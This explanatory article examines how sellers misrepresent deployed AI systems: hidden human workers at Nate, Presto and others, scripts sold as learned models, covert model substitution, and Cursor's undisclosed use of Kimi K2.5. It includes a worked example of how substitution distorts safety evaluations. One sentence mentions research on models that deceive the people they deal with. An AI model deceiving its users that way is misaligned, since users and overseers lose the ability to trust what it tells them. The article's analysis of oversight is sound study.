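# Misrepresentation of what a deployed AI system is, and how oversight can detect and prevent it

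## What it means to misrepresent a deployed system

A deployed AI system is one in practical use, such as a chatbot, a meeting assistant, or a model that other companies' software calls over the internet. People who use, buy, test or regulate such a system mostly rely on the seller's description of it, because they see its output but not what produces it. Sometimes that description is false. The seller may credit software with work that people do, present a simple script as a trained model, or serve one model under another's name.

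Fireflies, a start-up that sells meeting notes, misrepresented its product when it began in 2017. Its founders told customers that an AI would join their calls, and charged $100 a month for it. Co-founder Sam Udotong later admitted in a LinkedIn post that he and a partner, Krish Ramineni, had taken the notes by hand (Ngo, 2025, *Fireflies’ founder Sam Udotong admits early ‘AI’ transcription was done manually*). They dialled in as "Fred", sat in silence and sent the notes ten minutes later (Wilkins, *Founder Admits His “AI Transcription” Startup Was Just Him Joining People’s Meetings*). They did this for more than 100 meetings before automating the work. The description of the product was false even though customers got their notes quickly.

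### Three questions about a product

Misrepresentation of mechanism is a false or misleading account of what produces a product's output. Three questions bring it out:

1. Who does the work, people or software?
2. If software does it, what kind: hand-written rules, or a model that learned from data?
3. If a model does it, which model?

Many products combine human work with software, so describing them as simply "human" or "automated" is often too crude. A better measure is the automation rate, the share of tasks completed without any human work. The chief executive of the shopping app Nate told investors that it bought goods using AI, but the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero".

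Whether a system counts as AI is harder to settle, because the term can be defined broadly or narrowly. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) gives the examples of a hedge fund whose "AI-driven" strategy runs on rudimentary rules and banks whose "AI-powered" chatbots follow preprogrammed decision trees. Firms relabel regression models and even Excel tools in the same way. Velikodny treats adaptive learning as what distinguishes real AI. But rule-following programs were a major part of AI research for decades, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes them in its broad definition of an AI system. A bank therefore has some defence for calling a preprogrammed decision-tree chatbot "AI-powered", even if customers may find it weak, but none for calling it "machine learning". Specific claims are much easier to show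 false than vague ones, which is presumably one reason firms make vague claims.

A model's identity matters most when customers choose and pay by model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model substitution for a provider's covert use of a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The replacement may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a version with extra training. It may also be a compressed copy of the advertised model, whose numbers the provider has rounded to save memory and computing cost. A compressed copy keeps much of the original's ability, so whether it counts as misrepresentation is debatable and depends on what the provider promised.

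The definition does not require bad intent. A provider may swap models to raise its margin, but Cai and colleagues note that it may also do so because the requested model is overloaded. The customer has a false description in both cases. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence of a swap from evidence of intent. An unstable service can give odd answers while running the model it names. Answers that match the known behavior of another model are stronger evidence of a swap, but they are still only probable evidence, and they do not show what the operator intended.

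### The parts of a deployed system

Here, a model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models learned to do this from data. Their weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a network. Sun and colleagues define a present-day model as its trained weights and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. By that definition, a company that changes the weights has a different model, even if it keeps the old name. A base model is an existing model that a company trains further to make its own product, so two products with different names and owners can share most of their training.

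An AI system includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A system also includes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the company running the product places before the user's input. The prompt can change the answers a great deal, but Sun and colleagues count it as outside the model because it contains no trained weights. A seller can therefore name the right model and still mislead, for instance by removing the safety instructions or filters that customers believe are in place.

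Most businesses reach a model through an endpoint, an online address where customers send requests for a named model. The company that operates the endpoint, called the host, runs the model and sells access to it, though somebody else often made the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, any number of hosts can offer that model under the same name, and customers have to trust each host to run the model it names. The name sent with a request is only text, and as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *IDs for AI Systems*, anyone can copy it.

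Routing, the automatic choice of which model answers a request, is ordinary engineering. A provider might send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. Routing becomes misrepresentation when the provider names one model and the router picks another without the customer's knowledge.

### What the definition leaves out

Regulators and lawyers use a wider term, AI washing, for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, sorts the practice into six types, ranging from wholly fictitious AI to ethics pledges with no policy behind them. Only some of this concerns how a system works. In one of Elsayed's examples, a seller advertises a service as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy", although people are part of the process. The first claim is about what does the work, and the second is about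 the quality of the results. A fully automatic product can fall far short of 99% accuracy, and careful clerks might exceed it. An inspector therefore has to check the two claims separately, because a good accuracy score doesn't show whether software or people did the work.

Human review that the seller discloses is not misrepresentation either, and buyers may want it in risky uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "human in the loop" to mean a person who reviews and approves an automated system's actions before they take effect. Wilkins reports that Udotong now claims Fireflies' early enterprise customers knew there was a "human in the loop" and did not mind. If they did know, the company did not deceive them. But the phrase fits badly, because there was no automated note-taker whose work a person could review.

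A prototype openly run by people is also not misrepresentation. Udotong advised other founders to test an idea by "becoming the product yourself", and a founder can do that honestly. A founder who offers notes taken by hand this month and by software next year learns just as much about whether customers want notes as one who misrepresents the product by saying the software already exists.

A seller can misrepresent how a system works even if the system's model answers every question truthfully, or if the system contains no model at all. This is separate from deception by a model itself. Safety researchers study whether models induce false beliefs in the people they deal with, which a model may do even in a product that its maker has described accurately.

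Even with these exclusions, good performance is not a defence. The Fireflies notes arrived as promised, but a customer might let software into a confidential meeting and refuse a stranger. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which false AI claims raised the performance participants expected but did not improve their actual results. The experiment was based on Fitts' law, which relates the time a person needs to hit a target to the target's distance and width. The paper argues that this is a problem of consent, because people who form expectations from a false description have lost some of their ability to choose a tool before they use it.

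### Why oversight depends on the description

Each passenger aircraft has a tail number that can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to argue for identifiers on AI systems. Without them, a user may be unable to check whether a system has a safety certificate, and an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an accident. An identifier helps only if it belongs to the system that is running. In "instance spoofing", one of the attacks they consider, someone attaches a genuine identifier to a different system. The certificate is still genuine and its signature valid, but it doesn't apply to the system in use. Similarly, after a model substitution, a published safety evaluation may be genuine but doesn't apply to the model that is running.

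All the usual instruments of oversight depend on correctly identifying the deployed system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. This assumes that the inspector has the right system. A contract is for a particular model or level of automation. An incident report is meant to warn other users of the same system, but if it names the wrong one, the warning goes to the wrong people.

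Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors can look inside the company, but at the lower levels they still rely heavily on what it tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

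Courts also need a description of the deployed system. Sun and colleagues discuss a case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application in China, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components they had added led the model to produce the material. To reach that finding, it had to know which parts the developers had supplied.

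### A worked example

Partial substitution, where a provider swaps the model on only a fraction of requests, shows how far a safety figure can drift from the service it is supposed to describe. Suppose an evaluator tests model A and finds that it gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests. Model B is cheaper to run and gives harmful answers to 6%. A provider advertises A but secretly sends a fifth of its traffic to B. Cai and colleagues treat the output of such a service as a weighted mixture of the two models, and the same weights give the rate of harmful answers:

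0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 0.8% + 1.2% = 2%

The real rate is twice the reported one. In 100,000 requests like those in the test, users receive about 2,000 harmful answers instead of 1,000, and 1,200 of them come from B, which the published evaluation does not cover. If a share *q* of traffic goes to B, the rate is 1% plus *q* times five percentage points, so sending one request in twenty to B raises the rate to 1.25%.

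This calculation assumes that the provider randomly chooses which fifth of the requests goes to B. If B receives more than its share of the risky requests, the true rate is higher, and a customer whose requests all go to B faces the full 6% rate. A quick check would reveal little, because an outsider who sends 100 test requests should expect one harmful answer from A alone and two from the mixture, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

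The error can also harm the maker of model A. An evaluator who tests this endpoint in good faith would report a 2% rate for A, double the true rate. Zhang and colleagues write that a substitute hides the named model's dangers if it behaves better than that model, and makes attacks on that model look more effective than they are if it behaves worse.

### Who relies on the description

When a system is misrepresented, users cannot make informed choices, including about who sees their data. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* suggests that people who know little about AI may be least able to discount marketing claims, though its experiment did not settle this.

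Business customers lose more, because they build on what they buy. A firm that chooses a model after testing it, then receives a different one, has wasted its tests and may unknowingly be breaking promises to its own customers. Investors pay because they expect the product to serve many more people at little extra cost. Software can sometimes do that, but a service that people run by hand needs more workers as it adds customers. Misrepresentation also harms honest competitors, and Velikodny counts the distortion of competition among the main harms of AI washing.

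Researchers lose the ability to repeat each other's work. When they credit results to a named model but used an unverified endpoint, neither they nor their readers can tell what produced those results. Zhang and colleagues found 187 papers that used "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Evaluators risk losing credibility because their names stay on a safety result after the provider has changed the system they tested.

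For regulators, the description of a system often determines who owes which duty. The European Union's AI Act places different obligations on those who provide models and those who provide or deploy systems. A regulator with the wrong model on file may send its demands to a company that had no part in the product, or order a repair to software the product doesn't use. Whether a false description is also unlawful depends on further tests, such as whether it was material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's or customer's decision.

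## Human workers behind products sold as automated

Nate, the maker of a shopping app, is the most detailed public example of a company accused of selling human work as software. Albert Saniger founded it in 2018 to speed up online checkout. The company promised that when a shopper tapped "buy" in the app for an item on a retailer's site, the app would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and complete the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors announced fraud charges against Saniger, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, filed a parallel civil complaint. Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to *The First Real Test*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, so most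 of what follows about Nate is allegation.

### What Nate allegedly did

Saniger's pitch documents described Nate as able to shop "without human intervention". When an investor asked how often a human had to get involved, the SEC (2025) alleges, Saniger replied in February 2020 that the success rate for "the automation piece only" was 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. "Success" is ambiguous, because an order that a contractor types in by hand also succeeds, but the investor had asked about human involvement. The SEC alleges that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually every order at the time. The investor put in $4 million about five weeks after Saniger's reply.

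By the SEC's account, Nate still had no working AI when it closed a funding round of about $34 million in June 2021. That month, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". From that autumn, simple scripts called bots handled a significant share of orders. The Information, the news site that questioned the company's claims in 2022, reported more cautiously that workers entered the data for "a significant portion" of the 2021 transactions.

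The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that hundreds of "purchasing assistants" in a Philippine call centre completed the orders. Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate, on the grounds that the data was a "trade secret". According to the SEC, he also told the automation engineers not to report on the AI's progress to other employees, so most of the staff did not know that people were completing the orders.

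Investors allegedly saw a staged version of the product. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. After a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog in October 2021, Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania, according to the indictment quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports from the same indictment that Saniger had investors' orders moved to the front of the queue, so they probably never noticed the delay.

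An employee of one investor had tried the app before the investment, and the purchase appeared to work. This was a weak test, because a hidden worker can complete a purchase too, and Saniger had arranged the trial. Anonymous purchases would have revealed more, mainly through their timing. Saniger told another investor that an order took ten seconds on average, but The Information found that workers sometimes placed orders hours after the shopper had tapped the button. If a New York checkout app slows down after a storm in the Philippines, it also probably relies on people as well as software.

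### How Presto redefined "intervention"

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a product that took orders at drive-thru restaurants. The evidence about Presto is firmer than the evidence about Nate. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), but those findings quote internal messages. Presto had also disclosed the main facts itself in late 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating.

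Presto first installed its own version of the system in restaurants in September 2022. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text. An agent in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software then turned the confirmation into speech for the customer. The system could not process any order without an agent. In June 2023 Presto began piloting a version that could complete some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70% of orders.

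Presto meanwhile gave investors an "automated order completion" rate and a "non-intervention" rate, which it used interchangeably and put at 95% or more. It counted an order as free of intervention if none of the restaurant's own staff stepped in, whatever the off-site agents did. The table compares Presto's public wording with who was entering the orders at restaurants that used its own system. (Its largest customer used another company's technology.)

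| Date | Presto's public wording | Who entered the orders |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to May 2023 | The product eliminates human order taking | Off-site agents, every time |
| January 2023 | "Non-intervention" rate above 95% | Off-site agents, every time |
| August 2023 | Over 95% of orders taken "without any human intervention" | Agents every time at most sites, about 70% of the time at pilot sites |
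| November 2023 | Over 70% of orders need a human agent | As in August |
| December 2023 | Up to 95% of orders taken "without any restaurant staff intervention" | As in August, and now disclosed |

Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* compared the August and December wordings. "Any human" became "any restaurant staff" and, less obviously, "over 95%" became "up to 95%", which turned a minimum into a maximum. Presto disclosed in December that the average non-intervention rate on its own system was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%. The November disclosure was also incomplete, because the 70% figure applied only to the few pilot sites.

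Presto executives had seen the problem long before the November filing. In October 2022, one advised colleagues not to quote customers an "automation rate" because it implied that nobody was supervising, "which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that the company was giving investors a rate above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered Presto's shares had understood the published rates to exclude all human help, and learned otherwise only from the filing.

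### One hundred orders, two rates

Suppose a restaurant in the pilot takes 100 orders. The software completes 30 of them alone and off-site agents enter the other 70, as in Presto's disclosures. Suppose also that restaurant staff have to step in on 5 of those 70. The same day's work then gives two rates:

- Orders without help from restaurant staff: 100 − 5 = 95, a "non-intervention" rate of 95%.
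- Orders without help from anyone: 100 − 70 = 30, an automation rate of 30%.

Suppose the restaurant uses the older version instead. Agents enter all 100 orders, and restaurant staff step in on the same 5. The non-intervention rate is still 95%, but the automation rate is zero. Presto's figure would be the same for a product that handled nearly a third of orders and one that handled none, and the company could raise it by hiring better agents.

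An automation rate also depends on the unit counted. If 100 orders have three items each, and agents correct one item in 70 of the orders, the software gets 230 of 300 items right, or 77%. This is a reasonable measure of how well the software understands speech, but a poor guide to staffing, because somebody still has to attend to 70 orders. The percentage is informative only if the seller explains what counts as one task and whose help counts.

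### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Cameras and sensors track what each shopper takes, and Amazon sends a receipt after the shopper leaves. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery stores, and a story spread that people in India had been watching the shoppers all along.

In May 2023, The Information reported that over 1,000 workers in India were supporting the system in Amazon's cashier-free stores in mid-2022. Their work included labeling images and videos for training and double-checking some transactions. A broader version of the story went viral a year later, and The Information complained that online media had distorted its report. The most quoted number came from the same reporting. According to the summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000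 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

Amazon (2024) called the reports erroneous and wrote that its staff label data but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". A spokesperson made a similar denial in PYMNTS's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Pivot* but acknowledged that staff validate some shopping visits. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent the system, gave the fullest answer in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said that 700 "sounds high" but agreed that Amazon had annotated "a significant portion" of the early transactions in its large stores. He said the annotation was for training the algorithms and did not happen while the system was producing the receipt. According to Kumar, people do check a "very small percentage" of videos as part of the receipt process, for instance when the software's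 confidence falls below a threshold, but he would not give the percentage.

Much of this dispute is about whether workers reviewed the video before or after the receipt went out. A worker who checks the video beforehand is helping to produce the receipt, which lowers the automation rate, but if the worker labels it afterward to help train the next version of the software, the sale was still automatic. The figure of 700 reviews could include both kinds of work, and a single difficult sale might need several reviews. If every review had concerned a different sale and had come before the receipt, the automation rate would have been 30%. If Kumar is right about the receipt process, it was much closer to 100%.

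Other evidence is inconclusive. *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reports that receipts could arrive minutes to hours after a shopper left. People checking the receipts would cause such a delay, but slow computing could too. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) describes the workers as backup reviewers for problem transactions, which fits Kumar's account.

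Both sides agree that people in India labelled footage and checked some purchases. There is no good evidence that they watched shoppers live. The automation rate is unknown because Amazon has not published it. This is far from enough to show that Amazon misrepresented the product, although an executive's comparison of the technology to "magic" in a 2023 press release did not help customers understand it.

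### Builder.ai and its 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed start-up in London, sold custom apps through an AI assistant called Natasha. It became insolvent in May 2025. Soon afterwards, a claim spread on social media and then in the press that 700 engineers in India had been posing as its AI.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former Builder.ai engineers in June 2025 and concluded that the claim was false. The company had a real code-generating tool, built by a small team on existing language models, and it also used hundreds of human developers to build customers' apps. The viral story seems to have merged the two. It was not very plausible, because a language model produces pages of code within seconds, faster than a hidden engineer could type them.

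In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building was done by AI. Current and former employees told the newspaper that people did most of the work. There is reasonable evidence that the company overstated its automation in its early years and that human developers remained central to its business, but no good evidence that 700 of them impersonated a chatbot. The company collapsed after the discovery that it had greatly overstated its sales, not because of its claims about AI.

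### Remote operators of cars and robots

Driverless cars and robots also depend on people whom the passenger or owner does not see. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation most of the industry uses, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, such as whether a lane is closed, and the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes, so the car isn't driving itself even though it has no driver inside.

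Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says its remote workers only provide assistance. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged that some of them work in the Philippines. The company later told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. If most of the fleet is on the road and each worker helps one car at a time, workers can be helping only 2% or 3% of the cars at any moment. The staffing figure, if accurate, is therefore good evidence that people are not secretly driving the fleet, but it does not measure how often the cars send requests for help.

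Cruise, a self-driving car company that belonged to General Motors, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that workers intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, said that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Both figures can be true, although the first sounds much more alarming. A car that averages 12 miles an hour covers four miles in 20 minutes, so if it got 36 seconds of help every four miles, it would be getting help 3% of the time.

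Humanoid robots can also depend on remote human operators. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot priced at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it as it did the chores. 1X told buyers that its staff would operate the robot, with the owner's permission, for tasks it had not yet learned. Buyers may dislike letting a stranger see their home through the robot's cameras, but they can decide for themselves whether to accept this. Guests at Tesla's robot event in October 2024 were less well informed. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks and chatted, and press reports made clear only afterwards how much of this people had controlled remotely.

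A useful test of whether a product is "autonomous" is what it could still do if its connection to remote staff were cut. A car that needs occasional advice would still complete most trips and should stop safely on the others, so calling it autonomous is fair if the company also discloses the remote staff. A robot that could not do its advertised chores without an operator is remote-controlled for those chores, and calling it autonomous is misleading even if it balances and walks by itself. For products in between, the company needs to publish how often people help and what they do.

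### Why companies do it

The clearest motive is to attract investment. Nate raised more than $42 million, according to the SEC. Presto earned most of its revenue from tablets for paying at restaurant tables, but as it prepared to go public, it presented itself as an AI company with a large potential market. Investors put in about $55.5 million when it merged with a listed company.

Human workers also make an unfinished product good enough to sell. A Presto executive wrote in January 2022 that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern". Each order that the workers enter or correct can also be used to train the software.

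Many founders probably expect the software to work as advertised before anyone asks about it. Even by the prosecutors' account, Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology could never complete purchases consistently. Saniger may have sincerely expected it to work one day, but that would not make the statements about what it could already do true.

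### What the hidden work conceals

Privacy is the most direct concern for users. Nate's workers typed shoppers' contact and payment details into retailers' websites. As with the Fireflies notes, people may be willing to let software handle this information but not a stranger, and they may have legal rights over where it goes. The same applies to video of people shopping.

Customers cannot ask how a company treats its workers if they don't know the workers exist. CBS News connects the Nate case with a 2023 Washington Post investigation of "digital sweatshops" in the Philippines, where people refined AI models for the data company Scale AI. The investigation is a reason to ask about working conditions at Nate, though it is not evidence of what they were.

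Hiding human workers misleads investors about costs. According to CBS News, Saniger pitched a product that could handle 10,000 transactions a day. If each takes a worker three minutes, that is 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. At 100,000 transactions, it is about 625 shifts. Nate charged shoppers $1 per transaction, so a worker at this pace would bring in $20 an hour however large the company became. Presto has acknowledged that its off-site agents cost more as it adds restaurants.

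### Is human help just a stage of development?

Companies often reply, largely correctly, that human help is a normal part of building AI. Amazon points out that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system has to be accurate, and Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* calls Presto's use of people a common way to train AI. A company that removed people too early would sell a worse and perhaps dangerous product.

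That defence justifies using people, but Nate and Presto are accused of giving investors a false account of it. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger continued to claim after the 2022 news report that Nate used people only for payment risks, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases" among the purchases. Those uses would be ordinary for an AI company. The government alleges that people were completing purchases on a far larger scale than he claimed.

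If human help is only a stage of development, the automation rate should rise until the help is no longer needed. The rate for Presto's own system rose from zero in September 2022 to about 30% at its pilot sites in the second half of 2023. In 2024 Presto introduced a version called Pure AI that worked without the off-site agents, though it could still pass an order to restaurant staff. Gee Lefevre, then interim chief executive, told Restaurant Business that this version's efficiency was "significantly higher" but declined to give exact numbers. Lefevre also thought that the agents had stepped in too often and so limited what the software could learn, which counts against the argument that human help is there to train it. If the SEC is right, Nate's automation rate was about zero when Saniger quoted 93% to 97% in February 2020, and it was still about zero 16 months later.

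## Scripts and borrowed models sold as a company's own AI

A product with no hidden workers can still differ from what its seller describes. The seller may promise a model that learned from data but supply a simple script, or may present another company's technology as its own. Outsiders have fewer clues here than when workers are hidden, because software of any kind is fast, runs at night and doesn't slow down after a storm.

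### Hand-written rules and learned models

To automate buying a shirt on a retailer's website, a programmer can write a script that finds the button labelled "Add to cart", clicks it, picks the size from the menu and pastes the address into the third box. The programmer has chosen every step. To build a learned model for the same job, engineers collect thousands of checkout pages with the correct actions marked, and a training program adjusts the model's weights until its predictions match those actions. Nobody writes a rule for finding the button, and the model may well find it on a site that was not among the examples.

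If the retailer changes the button's label to "Add to bag", the script fails on every order until someone edits it. That failure is easy to notice and explain. A learned model would probably handle the new label, but on one order in 200 it might pick the wrong size or tick the box for a subscription, and there would be no line of code to correct.

An inspector therefore has to test scripts and models differently. A script with ten yes-or-no choices has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through it, so the inspector can try them all. A model's weights are nearly unreadable, so the inspector has to sample its behavior. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random test orders all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 orders without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This holds only for orders like those in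 the test, and only until the company retrains the model. The inspector also needs to know what data the model was trained on, since a hiring model trained on a firm's past choices can reproduce the firm's past discrimination.

The applicable law may also differ. The EU's AI Act covers "AI systems" and leaves out software that only executes rules people wrote. The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing, whatever technique is used. An overseer who believes a false description may therefore apply the wrong law and the wrong tests.

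### Nate's bots

Nate, the shopping app with the hidden call centre, allegedly came to use scripts too. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, had repeatedly told people that the app did not use bots, or "dumb bots", as he called them. In autumn 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, he allegedly directed his engineers to build bots, while customers and investors still believed that AI was placing the orders.

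Scripted bots make the automation rate harder to interpret. If bots complete 40 of 100 orders and people complete the other 60, the automation rate is 40%, even though a learned model completed none of the orders. That rate is a real improvement for anyone worried about staffing costs or privacy. But an investor who paid for AI that could shop anywhere on the internet has instead bought scripts that engineers must write and repair, perhaps one shop at a time.

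A tester could normally expose a script passed off as AI by ordering from an obscure shop that the engineers were unlikely to have prepared for, where a script would fail but a good model would often succeed. At Nate the test might not have worked, because a worker could have completed any order that the bots could not.

### Products without the promised technique

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, neither of which admitted or denied the findings. Delphia, based in Toronto, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that its clients' data made its artificial intelligence "smarter" at predicting which companies would succeed. It did have algorithms for managing portfolios, and Thomson Reuters explains that it planned to add information from sources such as clients' social media, bank accounts and online purchases. Delphia collected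 some client data intermittently but never fed any of it into the algorithms, so clients gave up some privacy without getting the promised benefit.

Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these claims false but did not say in its announcement what produced the forecasts instead. The *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), from the law firm Davis Polk, summarizes the allegation against both firms as that they never developed or used the AI algorithm they promised. That is clear enough for Delphia, which was missing a specific flow of data, but for Global Predictions it depends more on what counts as AI.

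In 2023, Cox Media Group, an American media company, began selling small businesses a marketing service called "Active Listening". The company claimed that AI detected relevant conversations through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a business could advertise to anyone nearby who had just mentioned needing its services. "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI", the company wrote on its website. When customers were skeptical, staff said the service used 570 data sources, including Amazon, Google and Samsung.

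The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, announced an action over the service in May 2026. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data and no AI to detect conversations. Cox bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. A business that paid for people within ten miles of Orlando could receive addresses from all over the country. Cox sold the service under its own brand but got it from a smaller firm, MindSift. The FTC announced that Cox, MindSift and a third company had agreed to pay $930,000 for refunds to Cox's customers. The orders became final in August, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

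Customers could have exposed the false claim about location by checking where a sample of the addresses came from. To test the claim about listening, they could have set up new phones with new email addresses, talked about roof repairs near half of them, and waited to see which addresses appeared on the list. Cox had described a fairly ordinary list-selling business as surveillance, apparently because surveillance was easier to sell. The FTC also pointed out that the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised, because nobody had properly consented to the recording.

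### Presto's borrowed speech recognition

Presto Automation, a drive-thru software company, misdescribed whose software it was selling. The SEC found that from November 2021 to September 2022, every unit of Presto Voice in commercial use ran on speech technology that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated. Presto did not begin developing its own until early 2022, but its public filings referred to "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology".

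A Presto press release in January 2022 described developing the product in partnership with Hi Auto. The SEC reasonably considered this inadequate, since "partnership" suggests that both companies contributed to the technology. Presto did not explain its reliance on Hi Auto until October 2023.

Using Hi Auto's system also left Presto unable to vouch for its own product. Presto told investors that 95% to 99% of orders at its largest customer were completed automatically, but it had taken these figures from Hi Auto without verifying them. Its executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but not in detail how much. An overseer who asked Presto about its automation rate would not have known that the answer was second-hand, and so would have had no reason to ask Hi Auto.

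### Composer 2 and its base model

The company behind Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, released the model Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which means training an existing model further on a large body of text and code. The post did not say that the existing model was Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for anyone to download.

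A developer who goes by Fynn discovered this within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displays each request, and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

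Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the post "a miss", as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named the base model and published both models' scores.

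| Test of coding ability | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own test) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot had, but that ratio doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor's training. Kimi K2.5 already achieved most of Composer 2's score on both public tests before Cursor began. The table's scores for Kimi come from Cursor's own runs. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would cut Composer 2's gain on that test to 0.7 points. Cursor's training made a large difference on tasks taken from its own engineers' work, and a smaller, less certain one elsewhere.

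The licence was another problem. A forum thread, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, quotes a clause requiring any commercial product built on the model that earns more than $20 million a month to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 to its users. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* puts Cursor's revenue in February 2026 at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. However, in a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had access through an "authorized commercial partnership" with the hosting company Fireworks AI. A partnership can have its own terms, and Moonshot can waive the clause. There is no good evidence that Cursor broke the licence, though it probably would have without such an agreement.

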